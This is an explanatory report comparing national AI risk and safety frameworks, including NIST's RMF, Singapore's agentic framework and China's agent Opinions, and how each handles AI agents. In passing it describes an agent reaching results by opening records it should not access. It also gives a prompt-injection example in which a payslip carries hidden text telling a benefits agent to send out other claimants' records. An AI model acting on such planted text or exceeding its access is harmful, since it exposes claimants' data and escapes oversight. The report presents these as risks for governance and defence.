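# How countries manage AI risk and assure AI safety: national frameworks compared, including their rules for AI agents

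## What is a national AI risk framework, and what counts as an AI agent?

A national AI risk framework is a document in which a government sets out how organisations should find, rank, reduce and monitor the risks of the AI systems they build or use. Most are advice, but a few are statutes with penalties. The United States, Singapore, China, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada and India have published such frameworks, and the European Union has a law that binds its 27 member countries. Since early 2026, several governments have also addressed AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal, usually by calling other software.

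### Risk and assurance

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency behind the country's main AI guidance, also treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Risk management is the routine for dealing with such risks, and most frameworks contain some version of the cycle in ISO 31000, the general international standard on the subject: set the context, identify the risks, analyse them, treat them, and monitor.

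A benefits office might put a chatbot on its website to answer questions about housing allowance. To set the context, the office writes down who will use the chatbot, which rules govern the allowance and how much error it will accept. Staff then list what could go wrong. The chatbot might give last year's opening hours, misstate the income limit, or reveal one claimant's details to another. To analyse the risk of wrong answers about eligibility, they read 500 logged answers on the subject and find ten errors. At 3,000 such questions a month, they can expect about 60 wrong answers. Wrong opening hours are more common, but the office ranks eligibility errors first because missing out on the allowance harms a family far more than a wasted bus trip. It treats the risk by making the chatbot quote the official rules and pass doubtful cases to a caseworker, though it could also have accepted the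 risk or withdrawn the chatbot. To monitor the risk, staff read a new sample of answers every month and whenever the rules change.

Assurance means producing and checking evidence that a system meets stated requirements. Suppose the office has promised that no more than one in 200 eligibility answers (0.5%) will be wrong. After the repair, it reads another 500 answers and finds two errors, a rate of 0.4%. An outside assessor might accept that result, or might ask for a larger sample because two errors in 500 are compatible with a true rate above 1%. The assessor may also think the promised limit is too lax, but choosing the limit is part of risk management, and assurance can only establish whether the system meets it.

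### Four kinds of document, and who issues them

The consequences of ignoring a framework depend on what kind of document it is. Binding law, such as the EU's AI Act, creates duties that an authority can enforce. Voluntary guidance describes good practice and lets organisations decide whether to follow it. Examples include IMDA's framework and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST (2026) released a draft of that framework's successor on 9 December. A technical standard contains requirements precise enough for an auditor to check one by one, and companies adopt it voluntarily unless a law or a customer's contract requires it. A test method or toolkit explains how to measure something or supplies the software to do so. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft out for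 public comment, is an example. "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system.

The best-known technical standard for managing AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation governs its AI work. The organisation must define what the system covers, assign responsibility to named people, assess risks, assess the effects of its AI on individuals and society, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 safeguards, and the organisation has to justify each one it leaves out. The structure follows that of ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, so a company already certified to that standard can reuse many of its processes. An independent certification body can audit the management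 system and certify it, but the certificate doesn't cover the AI product itself. The benefits office could be certified and still run a chatbot that gets the income limit wrong, as long as it had a working process for detecting such errors.

Some documents fit none of the four kinds neatly. One example is the "Implementation Opinions" on agents that three Chinese agencies issued in May 2026: the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, the state planning commission and the industry ministry. In the English translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the text consists largely of instructions to officials and encouragement to industry, with filing requirements, testing and product recalls expected for sensitive sectors. A company cannot violate the Opinions as it can a statute, but it would be rash to treat them as mere advice. Another example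 is the framework that the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) wrote for its bank examiners, which the banks they examine will presumably study just as closely.

Several kinds of organisation issue these frameworks. Ministries and regulators write the rules and much of the guidance. Standards bodies write technical standards, and NIST also writes guidance. Cyber security agencies deal with attacks on AI systems and, increasingly, attacks by them. AI safety or security institutes, which governments began to set up in late 2023, test advanced models and develop ways to test them. The American institute is part of NIST. In October 2026 it joined the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in writing *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of voluntary practices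 for incidents involving agents. The institute's place in government may be changing. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a news report that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House.

### "Super Intelligence" in US documents

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name follows from Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order is meant to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

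Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines Super Intelligence (SI) using the definition of AI already in federal law, which is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, for objectives that people set. This definition includes software as ordinary as a spam filter, whereas superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities.

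The law firm Wiley (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, says the order applies to new official correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, and does not change existing statutes, regulations, contracts or grants. This could change, as the order also told the president's science adviser to draft a legal definition of “super intelligence”, within 60 days according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

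By 30 September NIST had retitled its main AI page *Super intelligence*. Its draft successor to the AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 is called the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. In November NIST (2026) issued a draft "SI Report" on attacks against machine learning, with a new index of attacks on "Agentic SI Systems". The NSA has renamed its centre for AI security the Super Intelligence Security Center. Other agencies have been less thorough. Giella found both terms on one State Department page, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". Wiley warns of complications if federal wording diverges from international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes. Until Congress acts, readers comparing US and foreign documents can treat "SI" and "AI" as the same term.

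### What makes a system an agent

IMDA acknowledges that there is no consensus on what an agent is, but says agents commonly plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. It then breaks agents down into components, which is more helpful.

Suppose the benefits office wants its chatbot to file claims as well as answer questions. The chatbot already has a language *model*, which interprets questions and writes replies, and *instructions*, the standing text that sets its role and limits. It may also have *memory*, which keeps details from earlier conversations. To file a claim, it also needs *planning*, in which the model breaks the job into steps such as fetching the income record, filling in the form and submitting it. *Tools* are the software it calls to carry out those steps, in this case the records database and the claims system. *Protocols*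 are standard formats for exchanging data with tools and other agents, such as the Model Context Protocol for tools.

The last two components make an agent safer rather than more capable. IMDA added them to the list only in version 1.5 of its framework, after comments from more than 60 companies. *Safeguards*, which IMDA calls "controls", limit what the agent may see or change, check its behaviour against rules, or make it wait for a person's approval. *Logging* records what the agent did, so a caseworker can later find out why a submitted claim listed the wrong income.

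Two agents with the same components can differ enormously in what they can do, and IMDA describes this difference in terms of action-space and autonomy. **Action-space** is the range of actions an agent can take, which is determined by its tools and its permissions to use them. An agent may be limited to a sealed test environment, or it may have access to the organisation's internal systems or to outside services. In each case, it may be able only to read data or also to change it. An agent that operates a whole computer and browser can take nearly the same range of actions as a person at a desk. **Autonomy** is how far the agent decides for itself how to reach the goal, which depends on how detailed its instructions are and how often a person has to approve a step.

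An agent's action-space and autonomy vary independently. IMDA illustrates this with software engineering agents. One can search and read any file to diagnose a fault but cannot change anything, so it has a small action-space and a good deal of autonomy. Another can browse the web and modify files, but it has less autonomy because it must follow a fixed procedure or get human approval at each step. A third has a large action-space and high autonomy because it browses, writes code, runs tests and releases the result on its own.

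The distinction also matters in practice, because one of the two can be limited more reliably than the other. If the benefits agent has read-only access to the records database, it cannot alter a record there, whatever the model outputs. An instruction to ask before submitting a claim is weaker, because the model may not follow it. In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA warns that safeguards written into the prompt may be bypassed or "forgotten", and recommends enforcing human approval in the surrounding system where possible.

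### How the national definitions differ

China's Opinions define agents as intelligent systems capable of "autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". The clearest recent US definition comes from NIST, NSA and CISA, which describe AI agents as systems that can "interact with an environment, receive information, and autonomously execute actions" to pursue a specified goal.

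| | Singapore | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Some independent planning | Not in the definition, though decision-making is | Not in the definition |
| Goal | Set by the user | Not in the definition | Specified in advance, by whom is left open |
| Memory | Optional | Part of the definition | Not in the definition |
| Underlying model | Any kind in principle; the guidance covers agents built on generative models | Not in the definition | Typically at least one generative model |
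| Several agents | An "agentic AI system" may contain one agent or many | Not in the definition | One agent system may contain sub-agents |

Read literally, the definitions cover different systems. A fixed script that renews claims every month arguably meets the core of the US definition, though it doesn't fit the description of a typical system that comes after it. The script doesn't meet Singapore's definition because it doesn't plan. An agent that keeps nothing in memory still counts as an agent under Singapore's definition, but perhaps not under China's. That reading of China's definition depends on the exact wording of an English translation, and the Chinese text may not support it.

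The term "agentic AI" is even more likely to mislead. IMDA applies it even to a single agent. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) follows an OECD paper in generally applying it to systems of several co-ordinated agents. The benefits agent, working alone, would therefore be agentic AI under IMDA's usage but not under the OECD's.

Many other documents don't define agents separately. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) surveyed eleven frameworks and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI. The EU's AI Act and NIST's first framework cover agents only under the general category of AI systems, and the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, acknowledges that no formal legal definition exists. The lack of a common definition causes few problems for now, since most products sold as agents would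 meet all three definitions in the table and none of the three imposes a legal duty by itself. It will matter more if China introduces filing requirements for products defined as agents.

### Why agents strain older frameworks

Governments wrote most of their earlier frameworks for systems that produce a prediction or text for a person to read and act on. If a benefits chatbot misstates the income limit, the claimant can still ask a caseworker. But an agent that makes the same mistake submits a faulty claim, and perhaps a few hundred more before anyone checks the log. Singapore's IMDA notes that agents can act too fast for oversight to stop an unauthorised action.

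Errors also build up across steps. If each step of a task succeeds 99% of the time and nothing catches the failures, a 20-step task comes out right only about 82% of the time. Tools give attackers another route, prompt injection, in which they plant text in material an agent reads to make it follow their instructions. An attacker might hide a line in an uploaded payslip instructing the benefits agent to send them other claimants' records, which a chatbot with no access to those records could not do.

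Agents are also harder to test. A tester can compare a prediction with the right answer, but an agent may take a different path each time, and may reach the right result by opening records it should not have opened. Osmond and Jego argue that the testing and validation on which NIST's first framework relies fail for agents because they measure static outputs. They see a similar problem in the EU's AI Act, which divides duties between the provider who develops a system and the deployer who uses it. A deployer who takes a freely downloadable model, runs it in a loop and connects it to a live database has changed what the system can do, and in their view the Act gives no clear way to assign liability for what follows.

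They overstate their case in places. They argue against the AI Act that an agent's intermediate steps are inherently unforeseeable to its developer, which is hard to reconcile with their argument against the Information Commissioner's Office that an agent is strictly bound by its prompt and tools. Permissions make some actions foreseeable, or at least rule others out, but a prompt binds an agent much less firmly than they suppose. They also reject the idea that autonomy comes in degrees, arguing that a system either runs in a loop of reasoning, acting and observing or does not. That is fair as a description of the software, but an agent that must ask before every payment poses a different risk from one that does not have to. IMDA's notion of autonomy captures this difference, which a yes-or-no test would miss.

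IMDA regards the risks of AI agents as familiar ones, inherited from ordinary software and language models, that appear in new ways through planning, tools and protocols. It holds that existing principles still apply once they are translated into practice. That seems right for access limits and logging, which are long-established practices in computer security. It is less convincing for testing and dividing responsibility, because older frameworks assumed that there would be an output to check and a finished product for someone to be responsible for.

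## How are the voluntary frameworks built?

Nobody has to follow a voluntary framework, so its effect depends largely on whether readers can find the part that concerns them and work out what to do next. The United States and Singapore set out a process for organisations to follow, China starts from a catalogue of risks, and Japan sorts its advice by the reader's role. India and the United Kingdom address much of their material to public bodies rather than companies.

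### The NIST framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is for organisations of any size or sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directed NIST to produce it. NIST consulted on it through a formal request for information, three workshops, a concept paper and two public drafts.

Part 1 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework explains what AI risk is and why it is hard to measure, and lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. Such a system gives accurate and consistent results ("valid and reliable", in NIST's terms), does not endanger people, withstands attacks and faults, protects privacy, and treats people fairly. People can understand how it works and what its output means, and its operators are open about it and answer for what it does. NIST treats validity and reliability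 as the basis for the other characteristics, since a system that gives wrong answers is of little use however well it protects privacy. Part 2, the "Core", describes the risk management work.

NIST deliberately leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. The organisation should follow any limits set by law or sector rules, and otherwise define a "reasonable" tolerance of its own. Two benefits offices could therefore follow the framework, find the same error rate in the same chatbot, and reach opposite decisions about releasing it. NIST concedes that a risk management framework may be hard to apply where people cannot yet settle what is tolerable.

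The framework also has no separate chapters for developers and deployers. NIST calls everyone with an active role in a system's life cycle an "AI actor", an OECD term, and an appendix describes their tasks from design through to operation and monitoring. Testing takes place at every stage, and NIST considers it good practice to separate the people who verify a model from those who build or use it. But the Core is the same for everyone, so an office that buys a finished chatbot has to read the same list as the company that trained the model and decide for itself which entries apply.

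### Functions, categories and subcategories

The Core has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Each function contains categories, and each category contains subcategories, 72 in all.

| Function | Purpose | Categories | Subcategories | An example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set up the policies, roles and culture that the other functions depend on | 6 | 19 | Keep an inventory of AI systems (1.6) |
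| Map | Establish what the system is for, who it affects and what could go wrong | 5 | 18 | Determine and document risk tolerances (1.5) |
| Measure | Test the system and track its risks | 4 | 22 | Monitor the system's behaviour in production (2.4) |
| Manage | Decide which risks to treat, treat them and prepare for incidents | 4 | 13 | Document the risks that remain for buyers and users (1.4) |

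Map, Measure and Manage roughly match what the benefits office did when it set the context for its chatbot, counted the errors and repaired them. They apply to one system at a time. Govern covers the whole organisation, including matters that no single project team can settle, such as who trains the staff, how to handle suppliers' failures and which executives are accountable for decisions about risk.

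NIST expects most users to start with Govern, then move to Map, and then to Measure or Manage. It doesn't require that order, and an organisation can use only some of the subcategories. By the end of Map, the organisation should know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead with the AI system. If it goes ahead, it measures the most significant risks first and records any that it cannot or will not measure. In Manage, it uses the test results to decide again whether to proceed. It also has to consider whether something other than AI would do the job. It can reduce, avoid or accept each remaining high-priority risk, or transfer it to someone else, such as an insurer.

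Most subcategories describe a state of affairs rather than give an instruction. Govern 1.6, for instance, says that mechanisms for making an inventory of AI systems are in place, with resources that match the organisation's priorities. A small charity might meet this with a spreadsheet, while a bank might need a database and several staff to maintain it. This wording lets one text serve both, but it also makes the framework hard to audit, because the text doesn't specify how complete an inventory has to be or how often to update it. A customer therefore learns very little from a supplier's statement that it "follows the NIST framework" unless the supplier also names the subcategories it adopted and explains what it did about each.

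### From a subcategory to an action

NIST publishes an online companion of practical suggestions, the Playbook, with an entry for every subcategory. NIST says that it is not a checklist and that organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as they like. Each entry explains the subcategory, suggests actions, lists questions the organisation can answer in its records, and points to further reading. In several entries, that reading includes the self-assessment guide that accompanies Singapore's general AI framework.

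Manage 2.4 deals with switching a system off. Its one sentence in the Core says that an organisation has working mechanisms, and people who understand their responsibilities, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. In the Playbook, NIST's *Manage* explains that superseding means bypassing the system. It says any of these steps may be necessary when the system reaches the end of its life or its risks exceed the organisation's tolerance. They may also be necessary when the organisation lacks the capacity to repair the system, when a repair would fall short of the law or a standard, or when monitoring reveals an approaching danger that nobody can fix in time.

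Eight suggested actions follow, which the benefits office might apply like this. The office has an agent that files housing claims, and it has promised that no more than 0.5% of them will contain an error. It decides in advance that the duty manager will switch the agent off if errors in the weekly sample exceed 1%. One Monday the staff check 300 claims and find six with the wrong income, a rate of 2%. The duty manager stops the agent, and new claims go to caseworkers, who have kept a manual procedure. The office has already worked out what depends on the agent, so staff also know to look for claims that it had started but not submitted. They preserve the logs for any later legal review, search for the cause, and find that the agent was reading last year's income records. The office restarts the agent only after it meets written criteria, perhaps no more than two errors in 500 test claims.

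None of these numbers comes from NIST, which offers no thresholds. The Playbook sets out decisions to make before an incident, while there is still time to debate them. Its documentation questions also encourage this planning, for example by covering which staff have which authority and what procedures exist for retiring the system. Some suggestions are less useful. The suggestion to apply "protocols, resources and metrics" to decisions about deactivation adds little to the subcategory itself.

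The example also shows a gap in Manage 2.4, which was written before agents became widespread. Switching off a chatbot ends most of the harm it can do. But after the office switches off its agent, the six faulty claims and any others outside the sample are still in the claims system, and the agent's login may still work. The entry recommends looking into the consequences of a shutdown, but it has nothing specific on withdrawing an agent's credentials or reversing what it has already done. Other subcategories, on recovering from incidents and errors, would help with reversing the agent's actions.

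### Profiles

Adapting the framework's 72 general statements is a lot of work, so NIST uses "profiles", which are versions of the framework fitted to particular settings. A use-case profile applies the framework's functions to one application, such as hiring or fair housing. A cross-sectoral profile covers something many sectors share, such as using large language models or buying AI systems.

Another type of profile describes a single organisation's progress. The organisation records how it manages AI risks today in a Current Profile and how it wants to manage them in a Target Profile. It then plans work to close the gaps, prioritised by its needs and budget. After its Monday incident, the benefits office might record under Manage 2.4 that only one manager can stop the agent, and only on weekdays. Its target might be for someone to be able to stop the agent at any time and revoke its access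 to the claims system. NIST prescribes no template for these profiles, so two companies' profiles may be hard to compare.

NIST itself has published one major profile, on generative AI, in July 2024. According to the programme's main web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, the profile helps organisations identify the risks unique to generative AI and proposes actions to manage them. On 7 April 2026 NIST released a concept note outlining a planned profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water. The note did not change the framework, which remained at version 1.0.

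### The draft SI Risk Management Framework 2.0

NIST promised in 2023 to formally review the framework by 2028, but the revision has come earlier, partly for political reasons. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a notice above the online text of NIST's *Executive Summary*.

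The instruction affects the Core mainly where it covers diversity. Govern 3 is about workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, and under Map 1.2 the people who establish a system's context should reflect demographic diversity. NIST would almost certainly have to rewrite both to carry out the instruction. Govern 3 also contains a subcategory on who oversees AI systems and how people and systems divide the work, which is important for agents and would have to move elsewhere if NIST removed the category. None of the 72 subcategories mentions misinformation or climate change, though Measure 2.12, on the environmental impact of training models, is a borderline case.

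On 9 December 2026 NIST opened the draft of version 2.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework for public comment. The picture with the announcement shows the same four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, so organisations that have arranged their records around them will probably not have to start again. The changes still seem substantial, because under NIST's rules the first digit of the version number changes only with a major revision.

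Map 2.2 in version 1.0 covers documenting how people may use and oversee a system's output, but not how they may oversee its actions. Its successor in the new text is therefore one place to look for changes that concern agents. NIST will update the Playbook only after it has revised the framework, so the detailed suggestions are still those for version 1.0.

### Singapore's four dimensions

Singapore has instead published a new framework for each new kind of AI. Its Model AI Governance Framework, whose second edition dates from January 2020, covered systems that make or support decisions, such as a program that scores loan applications. It gave organisations guidance on internal governance, the degree of human involvement in decisions, the management of data and models, and communication with the people affected. A framework for generative AI followed in 2024. The first version of the framework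 for AI agents appeared in January 2026, followed by version 1.5 on 20 May and a further update on 5 June.

IMDA says that the agentic framework builds on the practices in the 2020 document. Both have four areas, which the agentic framework calls "dimensions", and both cover internal responsibility, human involvement and technical management. The main difference is that the 2020 framework starts with the organisation's governance structures, while the agentic framework starts with the agent and whether to use one at all.

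IMDA addresses organisations that want to deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. This readership is narrower than NIST's, so the text can be more direct. The benefits office could work through it roughly as follows.

The first dimension is to assess and bound the risks upfront. The office considers whether claims are suitable for an agent, given how serious and how likely errors would be. IMDA points out that ordinary software with fixed steps may serve some tasks better, and a yearly renewal in which nothing has changed is probably one of them. If the office still wants an agent for new claims, it limits the agent's tools and permissions when designing the system, and gives the agent its own identity so that staff can trace its actions.

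Next, the office makes humans meaningfully accountable by dividing responsibilities among its own staff and its suppliers and deciding which steps need a person's approval. IMDA also asks for regular audits of that approval, because people who see hundreds of correct proposals tend to stop reading them.

The third dimension, technical controls and processes, covers the agent's life cycle. Developers build safeguards around its planning and tools, and testers check that it carries out tasks accurately and obeys policy. The office then releases it gradually and keeps monitoring it. The final dimension is enabling end-user responsibility. Claimants learn what the agent can do, what data it can see and what they must check themselves. Caseworkers need more because they use the agent as part of their job. They have to supervise it and remain able to process a claim without it. NIST's subcategories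 have no close equivalent to the concern with keeping that ability. It matters in practice because the manual procedure the office relied on during its bad Monday works only while somebody still knows how to follow it.

IMDA describes the four dimensions as iterative. If an organisation finds something unusual during monitoring, it returns to the earlier dimensions and may tighten the agent's limits.

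IMDA kept this structure in version 1.5 and added detail. It added a discussion of risks that arise when several agents interact, and two factors for judging a use case: the complexity of the system and the use of third-party products. The section on accountability now separates companies that provide a platform for agents from those that build an application on it, which helps a buyer whose agent involves both. IMDA also suggests tracking how often human reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond, since a reviewer who approves everything within two seconds is presumably not checking the agent's work. Other additions cover how to choose among types of safeguard, how to manage changes when a small alteration can have large effects, and what happens to a business when its staff lose their skills.

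The largest addition is probably the case studies. There are 14 from companies and public bodies, among them Tencent, Google, Workday and the bank OCBC, as well as IMDA's own on the personal assistant OpenClaw. They serve some of the same purpose as the Playbook for NIST's framework. In the OpenClaw study, IMDA gives specific advice on each of the four dimensions in turn. For example, an organisation should use several agents with narrow tasks rather than one with access to everything, and it should attempt forbidden actions before deployment to check that the restrictions hold.

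The company studies are more concrete than anything in NIST's Playbook, but they are also partly advertisements. Dayos, which sells a platform for agents, says it replaced its own system for internal IT requests with an agent. Before release, it scored every type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Other companies could copy that method. Dayos also reports that the change took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. A cautious reader would most want to know how often the agent handles a request wrongly, but Dayos gives no figure for this.

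### China's catalogue of risks

China's national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT/CC, developed the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (September 2025) with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. A national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued version 1.0 a year earlier. The framework is separate from the May 2026 Implementation Opinions on agents and covers much more than they do.

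The Chinese framework opens with a statement of principles, followed by four main parts: a classification of AI risks; technical measures against them; governance measures such as laws, standards and international co-operation; and safety guidelines for those who develop, deploy and use AI. It gives readers a list of risks to start from, whereas NIST's framework gives them a procedure for finding the risks. The benefits office would find leaked personal data on the Chinese list, but under NIST's Map function it would have to identify that risk on its own. However, an organisation with a ready-made list may stop looking for other risks, and the list is unlikely to include the most unusual failures of a particular system.

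Unlike NIST's framework, the Chinese text also addresses both companies and the state. Its technical measures are mostly for companies, but many of its governance measures are for the state, and a company can do little with a recommendation to improve legislation. Version 2.0 added a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control over AI, a concern that Western readers tend to associate with safety institutes rather than Chinese regulators.

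The framework is not binding, but the bodies behind it also write China's cybersecurity standards and enforce its internet rules. Chinese companies would be wise to treat it as an early sign of what those standards and rules may contain.

### Japan, Australia, India and the United Kingdom

Japan's economy and communications ministries first published the AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024 and have since revised them. The guidelines distinguish AI developers, AI providers (who build AI into a product or service) and AI business users. Some principles apply to all three groups, including safety, fairness, privacy and transparency. Each group also has its own part of the guidelines, and a long appendix gives practical examples. In 2025 Japan also passed an AI law, which requires businesses to co-operate with government policy but has no penalties for those that don't. The guidelines therefore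 remain more useful to companies that want to know what to do in practice.

Australia has gone furthest in shortening its advice. In September 2024 it issued a Voluntary AI Safety Standard with ten "guardrails". In October 2025 the National AI Centre's Guidance for AI Adoption condensed them into six practices: decide who is accountable, understand impacts and plan accordingly, measure and manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. A short version covers the foundations for organisations that are just starting out, and a longer one gives governance and technical staff fuller instructions for the same six practices. Unlike with most of the documents here, a small business can begin with the short version and move to the longer one without learning a new scheme.

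India's AI Governance Guidelines, which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology released in November 2025, are closer to a national policy than to a manual for companies. They begin with seven principles, one of which is "innovation over restraint", followed by recommendations under six headings, including infrastructure, training and institutions. They then set out an action plan for the government and end with brief practical guidance for companies and regulators. The guidelines identify the public bodies India plans to set up and the existing laws the government expects companies to obey, but they don't give companies a procedure for assessing a system such as a chatbot.

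In a March 2023 white paper, the UK government set out five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and the ability to contest a decision and obtain redress. It asked existing regulators to interpret them in their own fields. A bank therefore gets its guidance from the financial regulators, and anyone who handles personal data gets it from the Information Commissioner's Office. The advantage is that a regulator who knows mortgages can explain what fairness means for a mortgage. But a company whose product crosses several fields, such as an agent that reads medical records and makes payments, has to combine several sets of guidance into its own framework.

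### How the designs compare

| | Organised mainly by | Written mainly for | General or specific to agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: AI RMF 1.0 | Process | Developers, deployers and users, in one text | General |
| Singapore: agentic framework | Process | Deployers, including those that build their own agents | Specific to agents |
| China: AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Risk | Developers, deployers, users and the state | General |
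| Japan: AI Guidelines for Business | Role | Developers, providers and business users, in separate parts | General |
| Australia: Guidance for AI Adoption | Process | Organisations that adopt or develop AI | General |
| India: AI Governance Guidelines | Principle and policy area | The government first, then industry | General |
| United Kingdom: five principles | Principle, then sector | Regulators, and through them companies | General |

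The labels in the table are simplified, since China's framework ends with guidelines by role and Japan's begins with principles common to every role. But the labels still show where a reader will have trouble. Readers of a framework built around a process have to list the dangers themselves. If the framework is built around a list of dangers, they have to work out who in the organisation should deal with each one and when.

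Agents make frameworks sorted by role harder to use, though that design looks the most convenient because readers can turn straight to their own part. Suppose the benefits office buys a chatbot and uses it unmodified. Under Japan's framework it is a business user, with one part to read in addition to the common principles. If its IT staff then connect the chatbot to the claims database and let it submit forms, the office has done some of what a provider does, and perhaps a little of what a developer does, without buying anything new or noticing that its role has changed. NIST avoids this problem by giving everyone the same list, but each reader then has to sort through it. IMDA's solution seems better for this case. It writes for the organisation that puts the agent to work, whoever built it, and has that organisation agree with its suppliers on who is responsible for what.

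One drawback of a framework specific to agents is that it dates quickly. IMDA revised its text after four months and updated it again in June, barely two weeks later. Version 1.0 of NIST's framework lasted nearly four years before a draft successor appeared, and most of its subcategories still make sense for agents if the reader already knows what can go wrong with them. An organisation could reasonably use NIST's framework for the parts that change slowly, such as the inventory, named responsibilities and records, and Singapore's for the design of the agent.

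## Where do governments impose legal duties?

NIST's and Singapore's frameworks are voluntary, but China, South Korea and the European Union have made some risk-management duties compulsory, and the US government has used its power over exports to take AI models off the market. None of the rules below is specific to agents, so a company with an agent first has to work out which general category the agent falls into.

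| Rule | Who has to comply | Main duty | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: generative AI measures (2023) | Providers of generative AI services to the mainland public | Assess security and file the algorithm, if the service can sway public opinion | Suspension of the service, plus penalties under data and cybersecurity laws |
| China: AI companion measures (2026) | Providers of services that simulate a person for lasting emotional contact, and app stores | Assess safety before launch and report to the provincial regulator | RMB 200,000 (about $30,000) and an order to stop the service |
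| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Businesses that develop AI or offer products built on it | Manage the risks of high-impact AI and of the largest models | KRW 30 million (about $20,000) |
| EU: AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly providers, with some duties for deployers | Run a risk-management system throughout the product's life | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU: AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of the models | Document the model and, for the most powerful, assess and reduce systemic risks | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
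| California: SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | $1 million |

Singapore, the United Kingdom, Japan, Australia, Canada and India rely mainly on guidance and older laws, such as those on data protection and consumer rights. Canada also binds its own federal departments through a directive on automated decisions.

### The legal force of China's Opinions on agents

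China's Implementation Opinions of 8 May 2026 deal with agents more directly than any of these rules, but they contain almost nothing that a regulator could fine a company for violating. Some summaries instead describe the Opinions as enforceable since July 2026, with mandatory filing for agents, and Zhao's *China's new AI rules* counts agents among the subjects of three regulatory developments that month.

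The first reason to doubt this is the document's form. In the bilingual text from the newsletter Sinocism, the three agencies call it 实施意见, or "implementation opinions", a type of document that Chinese authorities normally use for policy. By contrast, five agencies issued the AI companion rules as Order No. 21 on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July, according to a translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Chinese ministries usually issue binding rules through a numbered order like this.

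Geopolitechs' translation of the Opinions contains no starting date, penalties or list of sensitive sectors. Its 38 numbered items mostly use verbs such as "develop", "explore" and "support". One passage separates the decisions that users must make from those an agent may make alone, but it leaves others to define which decisions belong in each group.

Chinese officials have not described the Opinions as a law either. Asked about next steps, a Cyberspace Administration official said the agencies would improve supporting policies and co-ordinate their work, but gave companies no deadline. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), carried on the central government's website, uses the term "implementation guidelines". Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* also classes the Opinions as a policy document and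 notes that China has no dedicated rules for agents yet. The July date probably comes from the AI companion rules, which took effect on 15 July, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026).

### China's two tiers

Item 11 of the Opinions outlines how regulators should treat agents in future. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the Cyberspace Administration and the sector's own regulator decide which uses to permit. They then apply measures such as testing, recalls and filing, in which a company registers its product with the authority and supplies information about it. The Opinions don't explain what recalling an agent involves, but it would presumably mean withdrawing or replacing a version of the software.

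For lower-risk uses, such as entertainment and office work, the agencies expect companies to assess their own compliance and report information. Platforms write rules for the agents they distribute. Industry bodies write codes of conduct and may also run a voluntary credit scheme that marks down companies for false advertising or hiding defects.

The benefits office's claims agent would almost certainly fall into the upper tier. The Opinions encourage agents that assist with administrative approvals, but Geopolitechs expects such agents to face far stricter filing, testing and liability requirements than an ordinary office assistant. It expects the same for agents in medicine, finance, the courts and policing. An agent that shops and pays bills for a consumer is harder to place, because the use is everyday but a mistake can empty the consumer's bank account.

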